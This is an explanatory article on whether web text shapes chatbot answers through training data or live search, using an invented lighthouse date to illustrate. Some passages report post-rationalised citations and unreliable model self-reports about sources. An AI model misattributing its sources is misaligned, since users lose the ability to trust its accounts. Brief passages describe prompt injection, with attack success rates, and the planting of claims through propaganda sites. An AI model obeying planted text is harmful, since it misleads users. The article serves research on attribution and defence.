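# Training data or live search: telling apart two ways web text influences chatbots

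## How web text reaches a chatbot's answer by two routes

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini combines an interface and some tools with a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of a text. Most of what the model can state about the world comes from text that people wrote, much of it from the web. So anyone who publishes a web page has some chance of changing what a chatbot tells other people.

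Web text can influence a chatbot's answers in two ways. In training-time influence, a text affects answers because it was in the data that set the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model continues any text. In retrieval-time influence, a text affects an answer because a search tool fetched it and showed it to the model while the model was answering. Reports about propaganda, damaged reputations and planted behaviours often demonstrate one of these and claim the other. This confusion matters in practice because a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

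Suppose a hobbyist's website says that a Dutch engineer built the lighthouse at Carrow Point (an invented place) in 1791. The true date is 1856, and a handful of local-history sites have it right. A user later asks a chatbot how old the lighthouse is. What has to happen for the chatbot to say it was built in 1791?

### From the page into the weights

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is a detailed public guide to the training route. In it, Meta's Llama team describes how it made a family of models that anyone can download. The largest, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights. Developers of closed models publish less about their pipelines. The details surely differ, but the broad order of steps is probably similar.

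Training has two stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant with particular behaviour. If the lighthouse page influences the model through training, it almost certainly does so during pretraining.

First, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, must copy the page from the hobbyist's site. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and add crawls of their own. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a disclosure document for the model Claude Opus 5, lists Common Crawl alongside the company's own crawler, ClaudeBot, which gathered pages from March 2024 to July 2026. The corpus contains more than 10 trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. Anthropic also lists licensed datasets, conversations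 that users have allowed it to use, scans of physical texts, and synthetic text from other models. In principle, the 1791 claim could enter the corpus through one of these sources even if no crawler ever found the page, for instance if a user pasted it into one of those conversations.

The next step is filtering. Meta's team extracted each page's text and dropped whole domains that held a lot of personal information, adult material or content that broke the company's safety standards. It used simple rules to remove pages with excessive repetition or very unusual word distributions, then used classifiers to score the rest for quality. One classifier estimated whether a text was the kind Wikipedia would cite. Others predicted whether Llama 2, an older model, would classify a document as meeting a written list of quality requirements.

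None of this checks a date against a harbour archive, so a fluent, tidy page with the wrong year can score well while a clumsy page with the right year fails. A domain block might catch a site with a bad record, but a hobbyist's lighthouse page has little or no record to judge.

Meta's team then removed duplicates at the level of the address, the document and the line. When the crawl held several versions of a page at one address, the team kept the most recent, so if the hobbyist corrects the page before the last crawl, the version with the wrong year drops out. For whole documents, the team used MinHash, a technique that estimates how much two texts overlap, and removed near-copies. It also deleted any line that appeared more than six times within a batch of 30 million documents.

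The text that survives goes into a mix whose proportions don't simply follow the web's. Meta's team sorted pages by the kind of information in them and cut back categories that are too common on the web, such as arts and entertainment. The final mix was roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. The team also experimented with giving extra weight to small amounts of high-quality code and mathematics late in training. How often a page is used in training therefore depends partly on the kind of information it contains.

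During training, the software splits the page into tokens and runs the model over them. At every position, the model outputs a probability for each of the 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The training procedure compares this prediction with the token that actually comes next, then shifts all the weights by a tiny amount in the direction that would have made that token more probable. When the page reaches "the Carrow Point lighthouse dates from", this change makes 1791 a more probable continuation. The procedure doesn't store the page under its address, and nothing in the weights labels the date as coming from a particular hobbyist, so a model answering without search can't reliably name the source of a claim.

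Post-training follows. At Meta it ran over several rounds, each combining supervised finetuning, in which the model learns from examples of good replies, with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes replies more probable if people preferred them to an alternative. Post-training mostly shapes how the model behaves, but it can also hide or expose what the model learned in pretraining. One model may guess 1791 where another says that it doesn't know. Developers measure this. Anthropic (2026), for example, describes in its Transparency Hub asking Claude factual questions on 41 subjects with no online lookup and marking each reply as right, wrong or declined. A model may decline to answer even if its weights contain some trace of the claim.

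Finally the developer fixes the weights and releases the model. From then on every user of that version gets the same ones.

Usually very little of the lighthouse page is left by this point. A page of 500 words has about 3,000 characters. Llama 3's tokenizer averages 3.94 characters per token on English, so the page comes to around 760 tokens, or about one part in 20 billion of a pretraining run of 15.6 trillion tokens. A page's share of tokens isn't the same as its influence, and models do learn facts that few pages mention. Still, training on the page perhaps adjusts the weights once, slightly, toward its date, while each local-history site that gives 1856 adjusts them toward predicting that year at the same point in the sentence.

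Repetition changes this because each additional page with the wrong year pushes the model further toward it. Copying the page word for word to 500 websites would add little repetition, at least with a pipeline like Meta's, because document-level deduplication will remove most of the copies. Five hundred pages that make the same claim in different words are much more likely to survive. A claim also needs less repetition when nobody has written down the truth, as would be the case for 1791 if the local-history sites didn't exist.

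### From the page into the context window

The retrieval route starts from a finished model and depends on the context window, the text a model can read while answering, including any search results. These windows have become very large. Llama 3.1 405B has room for 128,000 tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation gives 1,050,000 for that model. More than 150 lighthouse pages without markup would fit in the smaller of the two. In practice, a series of earlier steps usually determines whether a page gets in, rather than the size of the window.

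The first is whether any search happens. Some products search for every question, or when the user presses a button. In others, the developer gives the model a search tool, and the model outputs either an answer or a request to use the tool. Models learn this behaviour in training. Meta's team added tool use in post-training, and Notebookcheck reported that Llama 3.1 405B could collect recent information through Brave Search. Users may also not control the setting. According to Anthropic's *Models overview*, an organisation's administrator can disable web search even for a model that supports it. If no search happens, the lighthouse page has no retrieval-time influence, however prominent it is on the web.

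If a search takes place, the model or another component turns the question into a query, and the wording affects which pages come up. A query for the age of Carrow Point lighthouse might bring up the local-history sites, but a user who asks about "the Dutch engineer who built Carrow Point" has supplied words that appear only on the false page.

The search engine then looks up the query in its index, a stored catalogue of pages that a crawler has visited. The name "live search" is slightly misleading, since the tool usually consults a recent copy of the web. Indexing a page can take anything from minutes to weeks, and the search can't find the page until then. The crawler used for indexing may be different from the one that collects training data.

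Ranking comes next, and it can largely determine how much influence a single page has. Search engines order results by how well the words match, how many other sites link to a page, how fresh it is, and other factors they don't disclose. A page with a false date for the Eiffel Tower would rank thousands of places below pages with the correct one. But if the index has only five pages about a lighthouse, a false one may well rank in the top five because it has so little competition.

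The system copies an excerpt from each of the top results, or sometimes the full text, into the context window next to the question. If it takes five excerpts of similar length, the false page, which made up one part in 20 billion of the pretraining text, now makes up a fifth of the retrieved text. The two fractions measure different things, so their ratio means little, but they explain why a page that would probably have no noticeable effect in training can reverse an answer when a search tool fetches it.

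The model then writes its answer as a continuation of everything in the window. Its weights still determine whether the reply repeats 1791, reports that sources disagree, or goes with the majority for 1856, so two models with identical search results can give different answers. Tests of prompt injection give a rough idea of how much the effect of outside text depends on the weights. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working, hoping the model will follow them as if the user had given them. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark of such attacks, an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts fell from 83.2% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 7.1% against Claude Haiku 5.5. However, a model's resistance to hidden commands may not carry over to wrong dates.

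Last, the product usually attaches a citation. This is the most visible difference from the training route, and people sometimes rely on it too heavily. A link to the hobbyist's page is good evidence that the tool fetched the page, but weaker evidence that the page caused the sentence beside it, because the model might have produced the same year without it. An excerpt can also shape an answer without being linked.

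### The formal difference

Write θ (theta) for the complete set of weights. A model with weights θ gives every possible answer a probability, and the bar in the notation stands for "given":

p_θ(answer | question)

Training changes θ. Retrieval leaves θ exactly as it was and adds a document d on the right of the bar:

p_θ(answer | question, d)

If the answer is "1791", training-time influence means that p_θ(1791 | question) is higher than it would have been without the page in the training corpus. Retrieval-time influence means that p_θ(1791 | question, d) is higher than p_θ(1791 | question). The same page can have both kinds of influence, since it may have affected θ during training two years ago and also be retrieved as d today.

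Each kind of influence has its own counterfactual test of whether the page made the difference. The test for training is to delete the page from the corpus, retrain the model to get new weights θ′, and check whether p_θ′(1791 | question) is lower than p_θ(1791 | question). The test for retrieval is to delete the page from the index and ask the same model the question again.

Testing for an effect by retraining takes far more computation than testing by retrieval. Pretraining Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. One retraining wouldn't be enough to detect a small effect, because two runs on the same data can come out slightly different if they start from different random values or take the documents in a different order. This makes retraining impractical for a minor subject such as a lighthouse. Whoever runs the search system can do the retrieval version in seconds, plus some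 repeats to average out the randomness in how a model words its answers.

When the page leaves the index, the result below it moves up, so the chatbot bases its second answer on a replacement document, e. The test therefore compares p_θ(1791 | question, d) with p_θ(1791 | question, e). If e is a copy of the false page on another site, the answer won't change, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that retrieval didn't affect the answer.

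### What the dates can rule out

Comparing dates is a much easier way to get evidence than retraining a model. A text can't have shaped a model's weights if it was written after training finished. For most models, developers publish a knowledge cutoff, the date after which little or no text entered the pretraining data. A reader can compare the page's date with this cutoff and the model's release date.

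Suppose the lighthouse page went online on February 15, 2024. Meta drew Llama 3's pretraining data from sources with knowledge up to the end of 2023, and the model card on Hugging Face's *Meta Llama 3.1 405B* page gives the cutoff as December 2023. The page therefore appeared about six weeks too late to be in the pretraining data, although it had been online for five months when Meta released the model on July 23, 2024, with the announcement *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024). A chatbot with a search tool could have fetched the page on the day a search engine indexed it in February, and Llama 3.1 405B with Brave Search could do so from the day of its release. If the same model gives 1791 without a search tool, the answer must have come from something else, perhaps an older page with the same mistake or a chance guess.

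For models from late 2026, the gap between cutoff and release is often shorter. The cutoffs below come from OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026). Anthropic also gives its model's release date. For GPT-6 Astra, the release date is the announcement date in LLM Reference, a catalogue of models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it is the model card's date in Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index.

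| Model | Stated knowledge cutoff | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | December 2023 | July 23, 2024 | nearly 7 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 30, 2026 | September 3, 2026 (announcement) | about 4 months |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | June 2026 | September 1, 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026; January 2025 in some domains | September 2, 2026 (model card) | 5 to 6 months; 19 to 20 in some domains |

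The lighthouse page is older than all of the 2026 cutoffs, so it could be in the weights, in the search results or in both, and its date can't show which. A date can rule out the training route but can't confirm it, because a page that was online before the cutoff may have been filtered out or never crawled.

A cutoff is also less sharp than a single date makes it look. In the Gemini entry, Google DeepMind warns that users will find updated information in some domains, while in others the model's knowledge stops at January 2025. Anthropic publishes two dates for its models, a "reliable knowledge" cutoff and a "training data" cutoff, which for Claude Opus 4.5 are May 2025 and August 2025. Such a gap probably exists because people keep writing about a month's events long after the month is over, so the last stretch before the data ends is thinly covered. Only the later date can be used to rule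 out the training route, but the two are easy to mix up. One Anthropic table gives February 2025 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* help page gives July 2025, presumably because the first is the reliable date and the second marks the end of the data.

Even that may not be late enough. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5* page puts both cutoffs in May 2026 and the release on July 24, yet the company's training summary for the model mentions data collected up to July. Both can be true, because a text collected in July may be decades old, and the summary also covers the prompts and preference data used in post-training, which a developer can keep gathering until shortly before release. Still, it is very unlikely, but not impossible, that a page from June 2026 influenced Claude Opus 5. A page published after the release date is a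 safer test, provided the developer hasn't changed the model's weights while keeping the same name.

None of these dates limits what search can fetch. Google's *Gemini models* documentation lists "Search grounding: Supported" and "Knowledge cutoff: January 2025" as separate properties of Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a model from November 2025. With grounding on, the model can answer from a page written that morning, even though its pretraining data ended in January.

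| | Training-time influence | Retrieval-time influence |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Months at least: the page has to wait for a crawl, a training run and a release | Minutes to weeks, until a search engine indexes the page |
| Who is affected | Potentially everyone who uses that model, in any product, with or without search | Only users whose question triggers a search that ranks the page high enough |
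| How long the effect lasts | As long as anyone runs those weights; a successor may learn the claim again if the page is still in the corpus | Until the page changes, leaves the index or drops in the ranking |
| What evidence it leaves | No link or record in the answer; the claim can appear with search off, and the page must predate the end of training | Often a citation, and a query and list of results in the system's logs; the page may be newer than the model |

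## How to test which route produced an answer

Only the companies that own the models and the indexes can run the two decisive tests, retraining the model without the page and deleting the page from the index. Someone who gets "1791" from a chatbot usually has a chat window, a browser and maybe paid access to the model through a developer interface. Seven useful tests are still available, though some need a model whose developer has published its weights or its training data. Most of the seven answer a narrower question than the one people want answered.

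### The date test

If a claim in a chatbot's answer first appeared after the model's training ended, it can't have come from the training data. This test depends on knowing when the claim first appeared and when training ended, and it is easy to get either date wrong.

The hobbyist may have copied 1791 from an old forum post, in which case the date on the hobbyist's page is irrelevant. Researchers who need new material work hard to establish when it first appeared. *BioStudyBench* (2026) draws its tasks from biomedical papers first made public after June 2026, the latest stated cutoff among the models it evaluated. It dated each paper by its earliest appearance on a preprint server, on a journal's website or in print, and excluded 95 candidates that had earlier preprints. Web claims rarely have such clear publication records, so a claim's "first published" date is usually the date of the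 earliest copy anyone has found.

It is hard to tell when a model's training data ends. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) measured the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a source that best matches a model's knowledge. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and computed each model's perplexity on every version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the one the model fits best. For models trained on the Pile, a public dataset with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020, the method gave March 2020. For RedPajama it gave 2019, even though the training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. New Common Crawl archives contain many old pages, and deduplication misses many near-copies, so older versions of an article can outnumber the newest one.

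The mismatch also appears in newer models. *LLMLagBench* (2025) put the effective cutoff of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, at September 2023, nearly a year before the declared cutoff. The model's answer when asked was September 2021, so a chatbot's own statement of its cutoff is very weak evidence.

The date test still works if a model's effective cutoff is earlier than the stated one, because a claim from after the stated date is still too new to be in the training data. The test can fail if the real cutoff is later, because the training data might then include the claim. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), the real cutoff can be a few months later than the stated one, and later preference data is one possible cause. Post-training can also happen long after pretraining. *MADE* (2026), a benchmark of reports on faulty medical devices,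 notes that Llama-3.3-Nemotron-49B-v1.5, a derivative of a Llama 3 model with the December 2023 cutoff, used post-training data released in July 2025. The Llama cutoff could therefore be 19 months too early for the derivative.

Telling a current model to ignore everything after a certain date is a poor substitute for using an older model. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark built on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, cites earlier work that gave such an instruction to models without reasoning. Those models held back facts causally linked to a later event only about 19% of the time.

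### The search-off test

In the search-off test, the tester asks the same model the same question with web search on and off. This works best through a developer interface, where the tester controls whether the model has a search tool. If an answer such as 1791 appears only with search on, the model needed retrieval to produce it. If it also appears with search off, the model can produce it from its weights alone, though perhaps only by guessing.

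Suzgun, Shen and colleagues ran a large version of this test in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026). Each day for two weeks in February 2026, they had a model generate 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's BBC reports on the US and Canada. Commercial models answered 89–97% of the questions correctly with search on and 51–61% with search off. Turning search off raised Grok 4's errors from 0.8 to 12.2 a day.

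The drop is strong evidence of retrieval, but a correct answer with search off doesn't prove that a particular text was in the training data. Every event came after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have trained on the reports, yet with search off they still scored far above the 20% expected from random choice among five options. Suzgun and colleagues attribute this to existing knowledge of the people and places in the news, informed inference and some lucky guesses. The lighthouse question has the same problem, since a model that makes up plausible dates will occasionally answer 1791. The investigator should ask the same question about a few lighthouses that nobody has written about and count how often the model gives that year.

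The test can also miss an answer the model learned in training. If a model gives 1791 in 10% of its answers with search off, there is about a 35% chance that 1791 won't appear in ten attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). With thirty attempts, that chance falls to about 4%.

The wording of a question also affects the answer. Vietnam's reform merged many administrative units into others. For one group of absorbed units, *ViAdminShift* found that 12 of 16 models gave only the old unit in 89–100% of answers when the prompt had no date. Many of these models knew about the reform but would seem ignorant of it unless the question named it. So if "How old is the lighthouse?" doesn't produce 1791, the claim may still be in the weights. But if it takes five increasingly leading questions to get it out, ordinary users will probably never see it.

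The hardest part is confirming whether the model actually searched. Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models that all had a search tool. GPT-5.3-chat ran searches on 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Even when a question can't be answered without a search, the models in *Look It Up* (2025) searched only 87.5–93.9% of the time. An investigator who compares answers with search turned on and off may therefore be comparing two sets of answers from memory.

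The instructions a product gives its model also affect how often it searches. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions from GPT-5.3-chat, its searches fell from 634 to 478. A test through the developer interface may therefore be weak evidence of how the consumer app built on the same model behaves.

Logs of the websites a chatbot visited can help show which route produced an answer, if they are complete. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined about 14,000 answers from search-enabled systems in spring 2025. The logs recorded no website visits for 34% of Gemini answers and 24% of GPT-4o answers. Some of those answers presumably came from memory, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that vendors also withhold part of the record. For GPT-4o, 7% of the citations pointed to pages that weren't in the log.

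A consumer chat window may not provide a log, so the best check is probably a control question whose answer can't be guessed and first appeared online that morning, such as the exact wording of a notice on a council website. A correct answer when search is supposedly off shows that the chatbot is still searching. A wrong answer is weaker evidence that search is off, since the tool may have searched and missed the page, or may search for some questions and not others. Each attempt should start in a new conversation, with any memory feature disabled, because an earlier result in the context window can supply the claim without a new search.

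### Citations

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of a citation. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering from fetched documents.) A citation is correct if the cited page supports the sentence. It is faithful if, in addition, the page was among the retrieved documents and had a causal effect on the sentence. A chatbot that already has the lighthouse's date in its weights can write the date first and then link to a page that contains it, which the paper calls post-rationalisation.

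One experiment tested Command R+, a model that Cohere trained to cite sources. The researchers had it answer questions from five retrieved passages, then added a short phrase from each answer to a different passage and asked again. The phrase was typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and gave no useful information. The model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when it came from a random document, and 57% of the time when it was a relevant passage that the model had previously ignored.

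The 57% figure is often quoted but should be interpreted with caution. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control run without the planted words. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After Khan and Bhuyan pasted four words from the answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon. Planting words moved 9–15% of citations in this way across three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on other web pages.

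The control made the biggest difference when the answer already cited the doctored passage for another sentence. The model cited that passage 79–90% of the time with the planted words and 100% of the time without them, so the planted words did not raise the citation rate. Wallat and colleagues reported 55% for their version of this condition but had no such control, so their figure is hard to interpret.

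Both experiments show that a model's choice of citation can depend on a superficial overlap of words. They don't measure how many citations in everyday use are unfaithful, only how often a citation changes when someone deliberately tries to trick the model. A citation that doesn't change could still have been added after the model had already produced its answer.

An uncited page may also have shaped the answer. Amani and colleagues split chatbot responses into individual claims and checked each one against the pages that the search had returned. Depending on the platform, 14–53% of claims had support only in pages that the chatbot had retrieved but not cited, and at least another 15–20% had no support in any retrieved page. The uncited pages could have supplied the claims that only they supported, but the model's weights might contain the same information. An investigator who reads only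 the linked pages will therefore miss many possible sources. Strauss and colleagues found that Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers.

A better test is to change the page. The hobbyist can change 1791 to 1793, wait for the search engine to index the new version, and ask again. An answer of 1793 is close to proof of retrieval, even if the chatbot doesn't cite the page. If the answer is still 1791, the search tool may be using an old copy or another site with the same mistake, or the year may come from the model's weights.

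One possible test is to ask the chatbot where it got the date. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what determines the reply in *Context or Knowledge*. They gave four open models a one-sentence document and a factual question, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Before asking this second question, they edited the model's cache, the stored intermediate results that a model reuses as it continues a text. Removing or replacing the document at this point never changed the reply. Copying in the cached question and answer from a run with a different document changed it every time, even though the wording of the question and answer was identical.

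The model's reply about its source therefore depends on a trace left by producing the answer, but that trace may record only that a supporting document was available, not that the model used it. A model that had seen "The capital of France is Paris" attributed its answer to the document, while one that had seen a sentence about Canada attributed the same answer to its own knowledge. Quite possibly both models used their own knowledge. Afendulev and colleagues don't claim that such reports are accurate in general.

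If a retrieved page matches what the model learned in training, the wording of the answer can't show which one produced it, so some researchers examine the model's internal states. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, compared these states in nine open models with and without a passage in the context window. They used the difference to try to predict whether the passage had been in the pretraining data. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, their predictions scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods based on how well the model predicts the passage scored about 0.55 to 0.60.

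Yu and colleagues' labels are doubtful, however, because they counted Wikipedia text from after February 2018 as unseen, even though their models included Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data runs to the end of 2023. The method may partly be detecting the age of the text. They also say that it can't certify the source of any single answer.

### Corpus search

An investigator can also search for the page's address in the index that Common Crawl publishes for each of its crawls, which takes a minute. A hit shows that Common Crawl saved a copy of the page on a certain date, but not that a developer used that crawl, that the page survived filtering and deduplication, or that training on it had any lasting effect on the weights.

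A miss doesn't settle much either, because developers run their own crawlers and text gets copied. RefinedWeb, a training dataset, deliberately excludes everything from wikipedia.org. Yet Cheng and colleagues found that a model trained only on RefinedWeb still showed a clear fit to Wikipedia articles from around January 2020, because other sites had republished the text.

Investigators can search the actual training data of a few models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for doing this with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes everything it trains on. The largest model's training data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Software can find a phrase in this list much as a reader finds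 a word in a dictionary.

Starting at each token in a chatbot's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that appears word for word in the training data. It discards runs that sit inside longer ones and keeps those with the rarest words, at most about one run for every 20 tokens in the answer, or 23 for an answer of 458 tokens. It then fetches up to ten documents for each run and ranks them by relevance. In tests on answers of about 458 tokens, the search and retrieval took 4.5 seconds on average.

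Liu and colleagues warn that users shouldn't interpret the matching documents as causes of the answer. The phrase "The lighthouse was built in" will match thousands of documents that have nothing to do with Carrow Point, and even a full match on the false sentence shows only that the model could have learned it there. Influence functions estimate how much each training document changed a given output, which is closer to measuring cause, but they need too much computation for trillions of tokens.

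Exact matching also fails when a model rewords its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a competing method on snippets longer than 15, because each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents share. A chatbot that turns "dates from 1791" into "a Dutch engineer completed it in 1791" would presumably break the match in the same way.

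### The completion test

In the completion test, researchers give a model the beginning of a document and check whether the model continues it word for word. They prefer to use a base model, one that has been pretrained but not post-trained, because an assistant may refuse or paraphrase. Few makers of commercial chatbots release base models, so this test mostly works on open models.

If a model continues a hobbyist's page exactly for several sentences, including an odd phrase or a spelling mistake, it has almost certainly memorised that page or a copy. The text has to be distinctive, because a model can complete more predictable text by working out the pattern or learning from similar texts. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) lists sequences that models could still complete after researchers had filtered them out of the training data, including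 a run of weekdays and dates in December, the alphabet with hyphens between the letters, and the American presidents with their terms of office.

Experimenters often prompt a model with 25 tokens from a document and check whether it reproduces the next 25. Using this test, *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) found that a small OLMo model had memorised many of its training documents, but these were mainly software licences and other boilerplate repeated across the web. Few people need to test for such text, and a single page about a lighthouse is much less likely to pass.

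Failing the test is therefore weak evidence that the text had no influence. A model can learn that the lighthouse dates from 1791 without being able to reproduce any sentence that says so. If the weights are public, the investigator can run a more sensitive test by comparing the probabilities the model gives to different years. A model that gives 1791 a much higher probability than 1789 or 1793 after "the Carrow Point lighthouse dates from" has learned something about the date, even if it would rarely write that year unprompted. The investigator still can't tell which page it learned from.

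### Controlled training

The strongest causal test is to run the retraining comparison from the previous section on a whole set of documents instead of a single page. Researchers can also vary the number of documents, for example from ten to ten thousand, to see how many it takes to have an effect.

Pretraining a separate model for each experiment is expensive. *Train Once, Answer All* partly solves this by putting many unrelated experiments into a single pretraining run. In one of these, the researchers took 1,000 sequences that an earlier model had memorised, removed every exact copy from the pretraining data, and tracked how many the new model could still complete. Sharing a run saves a lot of money, provided the experiments don't interfere with each other. Continuing to train a finished model on the documents in question is cheaper, but it probably exaggerates their effect because no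 later training dilutes it.

Such experiments are weaker evidence about commercial chatbots than about the models they train. The OLMo model has only about one billion weights, and a commercial model's filters might have removed the documents. Controlled training shows that a certain kind of document can change a certain kind of model, but only OpenAI could use it to show that a particular website changed a particular ChatGPT answer.

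### Planting an invented fact

An experimenter can test commercial chatbots without help from the developers by publishing a fact that nobody else could have written, for example that the foghorn at Carrow Point is called Old Marrable. The experimenter then asks several chatbots for the foghorn's name every week, with search on and with search off. The question must not contain the name.

If "Old Marrable" appears within a few days in answers with search on, but never with search off, it came through retrieval. If it appears with search off, but only in a model released months later, training is the obvious explanation. The experimenter should also invent a second name, publish it nowhere, and count how often it appears, to measure the rate of lucky guesses. That rate should be close to zero for a name and would be higher for a year.

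To refine the test, a site owner can publish several invented facts on separate pages with different rules for crawlers. Developers such as Anthropic run identifiable crawlers, so the owner can ask a training crawler to stay away from a page while letting a search crawler in. If the training crawler complies and no other site copies the fact, it can reach answers only through search.

This test fails mainly when the name spreads beyond the test page. If a blogger writes about the experiment, later models may learn the name from the blog. The experimenter's own chats could also enter a training set if the account's settings allow it, which is another reason to keep the name out of the questions. If the name never appears in an answer, the result is also ambiguous, because crawlers may never have visited the page.

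A positive result also has limited scope. An invented foghorn is a data void, a topic on which searches return little or no reliable material. A successful test shows how easily a claim spreads when nothing competes with it, but it provides little evidence about whether the same effort could change what chatbots say about a well-documented event. Because a successful test leaves false statements in real products, the invented fact should be harmless and not about a real person.

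Public events can serve the same purpose as planted facts. Vietnam's reform quickly changed many addresses, so models trained before it could only have learned the old ones. Unlike Old Marrable, the new addresses soon appeared in thousands of places, so nobody could trace them to a single page.

### Working out each route's share

Web text can often reach an answer through both training data and live search, so it makes sense to measure how much each one adds. Suppose researchers have two versions of a model, one trained with a set of pages containing a false claim and one trained without them, and can control whether the search tool returns one of those pages. They ask the same question many times in each of the four conditions and count how often the answer repeats the claim.

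| Share of answers that repeat the claim (invented) | Page not retrieved | Page retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| Pages not in the training data | 2% | 40% |
| Pages in the training data | 10% | 70% |

The 2% is the guess rate. Training alone adds 10 − 2 = 8 percentage points, and retrieval alone adds 40 − 2 = 38. If the effects simply added up, the model with both exposures would repeat the claim in 2 + 8 + 38 = 48% of its answers. The actual figure is 70%, and the extra 22 points are the interaction:

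interaction = 70 − 40 − 10 + 2 = 22

Because of the interaction, the share due to training has no single value. Training adds 8 points when the page isn't retrieved and 30 when it is. Retrieval adds 38 points for the model that never saw the pages in training and 60 for the one that did. Averaging the two figures for each route gives 19 points for training and 49 for retrieval, which sum to the full 68. But averaging is a convention, and another reasonable method could split the 22-point interaction differently.

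An outsider testing a real chatbot usually sees only the bottom row. Turning search off lowers the figure from 70% to 10%, a drop of 60 points, but this doesn't show that search alone is responsible for nearly all of the effect. Leaving the pages out of the training data would lower the figure by 30 points even with search on, and an outsider can't learn this from the bottom row. An older model from before the pages existed can stand in for the missing row, but it will differ from the current one in many other ways.

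With 200 answers in each condition, the 95% margin of error on the interaction is about ±10 points, so the 22-point interaction is clearly above zero. With 50 answers in each, the margin is about ±21 points, so the same interaction is barely distinguishable from zero.

A positive interaction also doesn't prove that the routes reinforce each other inside the model, because whether the interaction is positive can depend on the scale. Here, the combined effect in percentage points is larger than the sum of the separate effects, but it is slightly smaller than expected when measured in odds (the chance that the claim appears divided by the chance that it doesn't). Training multiplies the odds by about 5.4 and retrieval by about 33. Multiplying both factors predicts that the claim will appear in 78% of answers in the last condition, compared with the actual 70%. Percentage points are better for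 estimating how many users will see the claim.

### What common claims need

| Claim | What people often offer as proof | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "The training route is impossible here" | The page is newer than the stated cutoff | The earliest known copy of the claim is newer than the model's release, and the developer hasn't updated the weights since |
| "The model was trained on X" | X is in Common Crawl | X is in the model's actual training data, or the model completes a long and distinctive passage of X with search off |
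| "Training on X changed the model's answers" | The model repeats the claim with search off | Controlled training with and without X; for a closed model, a unique planted fact that appears with search off only in later releases, with an unpublished fact as a control |
| "The claim is in the weights" | One answer in a chat window with no citation | Repeated answers with the search tool removed, at a rate clearly above the guess rate |
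| "The chatbot got this from page X" | A link to X | The answer changes when someone edits or removes X, over repeated attempts |
| "X fooled the chatbot" | A screenshot of a false answer | Evidence that the chatbot presents the claim as true without the user supplying it, plus the evidence in the row above for retrieval or controlled training for the training route |
| "Chatbots repeat X's claims N% of the time" | A percentage from one round of questions | The exact prompts, products, dates and search settings, several attempts per prompt, and the guess rate; the figure alone says nothing about the route |
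| "Training and search reinforce each other" | The claim appears both with search on and with search off | All four conditions of the two-by-two comparison, with enough answers in each to separate the interaction from zero |

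## The case that propaganda is already in the training data

A government may be able to influence chatbots through their training data alone. If it publishes enough free text for enough years, developers will collect it, train on it, and release models that repeat some of it without linking to the source. Some researchers argue that this has already happened. Their evidence is much stronger for Chinese state media than for Pravda, the Russian network of websites the worry is named after.

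### Websites that people can hardly use

The term "LLM grooming" comes from *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), a report by the American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit. The Pravda sites it describes only republish automatically translated copies of articles and posts from Russian outlets such as RT and TASS and from pro-Russian Telegram channels. The American Sunlight Project counted 97 distinct sites on 182 domains and subdomains. Most target a country, but others target a language, an organisation such as NATO, or a politician such as Emmanuel Macron.

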